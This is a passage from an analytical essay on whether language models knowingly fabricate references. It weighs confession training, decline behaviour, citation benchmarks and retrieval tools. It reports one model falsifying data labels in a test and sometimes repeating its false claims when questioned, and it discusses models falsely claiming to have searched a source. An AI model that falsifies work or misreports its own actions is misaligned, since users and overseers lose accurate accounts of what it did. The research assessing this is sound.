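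The training makes the results harder to interpret because rewarding accurate confessions encourages a model both to be honest about what it knows and to get better at finding errors. A model that only got better at finding errors would confess more often without ever having hidden anything. Members of the team have said that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training. They also looked at incorrect confessions from before and after training and found none in which the model had deliberately left something out. The mistakes came from confusion or ambiguity. On that evidence, the training mostly made the confessions more thorough, and there may have been little concealment to remove.

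In other tests, models have repeated false statements when asked follow-up questions. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or didn't correct them. So we can't assume that a model will always admit a fault when asked, at least without training like OpenAI's.

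Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same answer to a second copy of the model, in a new session, and asking it to find the faults. The copy would see the text but have no record of how it was written. If it identified the invented references as well as the confessing model did, the confession would not be evidence that the model knew they were invented when it wrote them. If the confessing model did clearly better, it would probably be using information retained from writing the answer. Researchers would need to hide the original chain of thought from both, since the confessing model could otherwise reread its own note about plausible links instead of remembering it.

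The OpenAI researchers point out that a model won't confess to an error it doesn't recognize. This may explain many of the roughly 7% of hallucinations that the model failed to admit in the hallucination tests. Because admitting a hallucination earned a reward and carried no penalty, the model had little incentive to hide one. Like the errors that probes fail to flag, these unadmitted hallucinations are among the most likely to be sincere.

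## Whether models still fabricate when they may decline or can search

A model can admit that it invented a reference only after giving it, but a model that declines to give one may have had doubts early enough to act on them. Scoring that rewards guessing encourages a model to answer despite its doubts, so telling it that it may decline could reveal doubts it would otherwise leave unstated.

### What declining would show

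Suppose a model writes 100 references when it has to answer, 60 real and 40 invented, but only 50 when it may decline. If it can distinguish doubtful references from sound ones, most of those 50 should be real, say 45. That result would be good evidence that the model had usable information about which references were doubtful but did not act on it when it had to answer.

A model that invents fewer references than before may only have learned to refuse some requests, without judging any particular reference. If it used to give 60 real references and 40 invented ones, refusing half of all requests indiscriminately would leave about 30 real and 20 invented. It would invent half as many, but 40% of the references it gave would still be invented. A fall in the invented share of the references it still gives would therefore be much better evidence that it judges them than a fall in the number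 of inventions.

A model could also decline because a request concerns something unfamiliar, without judging any particular reference. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, the refusal seems to have depended on whether it recognised his name, before it had generated a title to doubt. Declining on this basis would also lower the share of invented references, because models invent more of them when the subject is unfamiliar.

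### Twenty-six models and 69 biomedical passages

After their Lancet audit, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested models directly in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They replaced one reference in each of 69 passages from published papers with a placeholder, then asked 26 models from eight developers for the complete missing reference, including an identifier. None of the models could search the web.

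The study looked up every title from 24,518 responses in four bibliographic indexes. It counted 55.4% of responses as fabricated because the title matched no indexed paper, and 30.9% as verifiable because they named a real paper with an identifier that led to it. Another 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. Models declined in only 1.7%.

The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 71.4% for Mistral Small, which produced about half of the group's fabrications.

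Two models account for about 85% of all refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%. No other model reached 3%, and most never declined. The table compares these two with three models that nearly always answered.

| Model | Declined | Fabricated, of all responses | Fabricated, of those answered | Verifiable, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 10.2% | 21.3% | 72.7% |
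| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 76.0% |

Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models only because it rarely answered. When it did answer, it invented references slightly more often than Opus 4.6, which almost never declined.

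Opus 4.8's behaviour looks more like refusing a type of request than judging each reference. If it knew the literature as well as Opus 4.6 and declined 52.1% of prompts at random, it would have fabricated about 8.9% of the time and given a verifiable reference about 37% of the time. The actual figures were 10.2% and 34.8%. If a model with Opus 4.6's knowledge could perfectly recognise its own inventions, it could have avoided fabricating altogether by declining only about 19% of prompts.

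The comparison isn't conclusive, because Opus 4.8 may have memorized fewer papers than Opus 4.6 and may have declined mostly the prompts on which it would have fabricated. It also uses only 382 responses from Opus 4.8. A better test would make Opus 4.8 answer the prompts it had declined and check how many of the references it gave were real.

Refusing a type of request can still reflect a reasonable doubt. Both models that often declined wrote that they couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information, which is true of most models working from memory. But if Opus 4.8 had this general doubt, it acted on it inconsistently, giving a reference in nearly half of its responses.

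The passages also allowed a test of whether models repeat false references from their training data. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues had removed a reference they had previously identified as fabricated. The models' answers had little in common with these originals: the titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. Few of the models' inventions can therefore be explained as repeating a false reference from the training data.

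### Real papers with invented co-authors

Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, models usually gave the correct first author and invented the others.

As with GPT-4 and real court cases, a model's failure to give the right details doesn't prove that it invented the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same share of verifiable references, but Sonnet got the authors right in 28.7% of them and Opus in 78.7%. An indirect query that asked for full author lists would underestimate how many real papers Sonnet can identify, although its answers would usually overlap somewhat because they would share the correct first author.

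The models could also have avoided inventing co-authors by naming the first author and writing "et al." for the rest. Topaz and colleagues accepted these shortened lists, which many published references use. This is a small form of declining, and models often didn't use it, though the prompt may have discouraged it by asking for a complete reference.

M. Z. Naser found a similar pattern in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the references he could match to a real work but in only 5% of those he couldn't. If models used it to avoid naming authors they were unsure of, we would expect the opposite. But published references to famous papers often contain "et al.", so the models may have been reproducing text from their training data.

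### Whether asking for citations causes the inventions

Naser tested his ten models on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and classed 41.7% of all their references as hallucinated. The rate was 74.1% when he asked for recent papers and 55.0% when he asked for foundational ones.

These figures can't all describe the same references, because no average of 74.1% and 55.0% can be as low as 41.7%. Naser gives no denominators for the two higher rates, but his prompts probably explain the mismatch. He asked models to recall papers in some prompts and to pick five from a list of candidates in others. The overall rate seems to include these picks, whereas the comparison of recent and foundational papers probably covers only recalled references.

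The reference counts support this. His design implies that each model received 606 requests to recall at least eight papers and 606 requests to pick five from a list. A model that followed the instructions would give at least 7,878 references, and six of the ten models gave between 7,745 and 8,952.

If this is right, the ranking of models partly measures how well they copy from a list. GPT-5-mini, the best performer at 11.4%, gave only 3,555 references. If it picked five papers from the list each time, as instructed, 525 references came from memory, less than one per request. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when their confidence is high, which would be a form of declining. But an output limit that cut their answers short would also produce these low counts.

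His hallucination rate also includes citations that weren't fabricated. He counted a reference as hallucinated if its match with a database record scored below 80 out of 100. But 58.3% of these references scored between 65 and 79, and when he had another model check 75 of those on the web, it found that 71 were real. Only 6% of those he counted as hallucinated had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. With a cut-off of 65, the range of rates across models falls from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%.

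Naser told models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and they gave no citations in 3,030 responses. He concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", but the result only shows that models obey an instruction not to cite. They might still invent citations when a prompt doesn't mention them.

Naboulsi came closer to testing this by asking some questions with no added instructions. He used 12 versions of open models from different stages of training and 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. When given only the bare question, the chat-trained models fabricated a citation in about 34% of answers. When he also asked for at least two academic citations, this rose to about 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%, so the request for citations had an effect beyond making answers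 longer. The bare questions aren't a perfect control either, because they concern particular works.

The same request had a different effect on three base models, which had no chat training. Their estimated fabrication rate fell from about 9% to 0.8%, largely because they seldom cited anything. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, responded more like the chat-trained models. So an invented citation can be "prompt-induced" and still depend on a tendency the model acquired in chat training.

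Naser's most useful evidence about sincerity comes from giving each prompt to the same model three times. References that appeared in at least two of the answers matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. He takes this to mean that models retrieve real references but invent fake ones afresh each time. The gap may be smaller for references recalled from memory, because papers picked from the same list would tend to recur and to be real.

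### Telling models not to guess

Naser's recall prompt told models, "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." A model confident in only three papers can't follow both instructions. If the higher rates cover recalled papers, more than half of the references failed his matching test despite the instruction to cite only papers the models were confident existed. The models implied unwarranted confidence by listing those references, but the quota pressured them to do so.

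Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on short factual questions, but the closest experiments on citations use instructions instead. In one condition, Naboulsi told models to say plainly if they weren't certain a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The share of answers containing any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

A third of his questions are about well-known works, a third are about real but obscure ones, and a third have no correct citation. This split lets us check whether the instruction had the same effect on all three kinds. The table shows what his published coefficients imply for a typical chat-trained model and a typical academic question.

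| What the question concerns | Chance of a fabricated citation, bare question | Same, with permission to be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16% | 12% |
| Real but obscure work | 35% | 6% |
| No correct citation exists | 70% | 18% |

These chances fell by about three-quarters or more for obscure and nonexistent works, but by only about a quarter for well-known ones. If the models had just cited less often across the board, the drops should have been proportionally similar. This is better evidence of usable doubt than Opus 4.8's refusals, because only the prompt changed, not the model's weights.

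The doubt may still be about the request rather than the reference. A model could decline a question about an obscure case as soon as it reads an unfamiliar name in it. The errors that remain for well-known works fit this explanation, since a familiar subject could make a model answer even when it can't recall a correct source. The figures also don't show how many correct references the models withheld. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about 78% of the citations that his pipeline had flagged as fabricated really were.

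Results for legal citations are harder to interpret. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) took legal questions from American court opinions and asked models for the cases the courts had cited. When the prompt also included an instruction beginning "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess," Llama-3.1-8B declined 37.3% of the time, Qwen3-14B 30.1% and Mistral-7B only 1.7%.

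The share of correct answers stayed close to zero with and without the instruction. Because so few answers were correct, a model that declined at random would look much the same as one that recognised its errors. The test also counts a real and relevant case as wrong if the court didn't cite it, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily an invented case. The instruction not to guess had almost no effect on Mistral, but we can't tell from this result whether Mistral had no doubts or had doubts and answered anyway.

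A model can decline selectively only if it recognises bad citations. *LegalCiteBench* also asks 21 models whether a citation has the wrong volume, page or series of law reports. Chen, Yin and Zhou conclude that models check citations better than they produce them, but their scoring makes this doubtful. A model gets 100 points for approving a correct citation and 20 for missing an error, so if half the citations are correct, a model that approves everything would average 60. Only SaulLM-54B, a model specialised for law, scored higher. But a wrong page number is probably harder to notice than an invented case, so a model could fail this test and still recognise some of its fabrications.

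### When the model can search

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for text related to the question and adds what it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers. If the search finds the right case, the model no longer has to rely on its training to determine whether the case exists.

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations on this basis. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested the company's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4.

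These rates include misdescriptions of real decisions as well as invented cases, so they don't measure how often the tools invent cases. Naboulsi cites them as evidence that fabrication persists even when a system queries a case-law database first, which is a stronger claim than the rates support. The figures are also from 2024 and may not describe current products.

If a search returns nothing useful, the model may fall back on memory. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model may also fabricate or corrupt details while processing the results, even when it has the right record. Limited memory can explain an invented reference when the search finds nothing, but not why a model changes the author names in a record in its prompt. That looks more like a copying error, or a tendency to write plausible names regardless of the record.

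A search can also give a model good grounds for a false belief. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, he attached the invented Varghese decision to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded the full text of the fake decision, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within a few days. A model that found Varghese there and cited it would have been wrong for the same reason as a careful lawyer who trusted the database.

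The two databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case that has the same volume and page number. A tool that checked only whether the link worked would therefore miss some invented cases.

### Claiming a search that never happened

A model that says "I checked this article on PubMed" makes a claim about its own actions as well as about the article.

Without searching, a model can determine whether an obscure article exists only from what training stored in its weights. It can normally determine whether it has searched from the conversation so far, which contains the text of a query and its results only if it ran a search. The memory limits that Guo and Li studied therefore don't explain a false claim of having searched, and such a claim is less likely to be a sincere mistake than a false claim that an article exists.

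It is still possible, though. Software may shorten a long conversation and remove the record, or another program may run the search and pass on only a summary. The model may also fail to use information in its context, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the letters of "PGGB".

The no-belief view offers another explanation. People who recommend sources often say they have checked them, so a model may add the same phrase because it suits the answer. ChatGPT told Schwartz that its invented cases were on Westlaw and LexisNexis, which is what a lawyer would say about real ones. It didn't say it had looked them up there, so this was another false claim about the cases rather than one about its own actions.

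Researchers could separate these explanations by asking for the same reference after a successful search, after a search that found nothing, and with no search. If a model claimed to have checked the source equally often in all three situations, its claims would be unrelated to what had happened, as the no-belief view predicts. If it instead correctly answered "no" when asked whether it had run a search, but still told users that it had checked, that would be much stronger evidence of misreporting than an invented title, especially if it made the false claim less often when the instructions penalised doing so.
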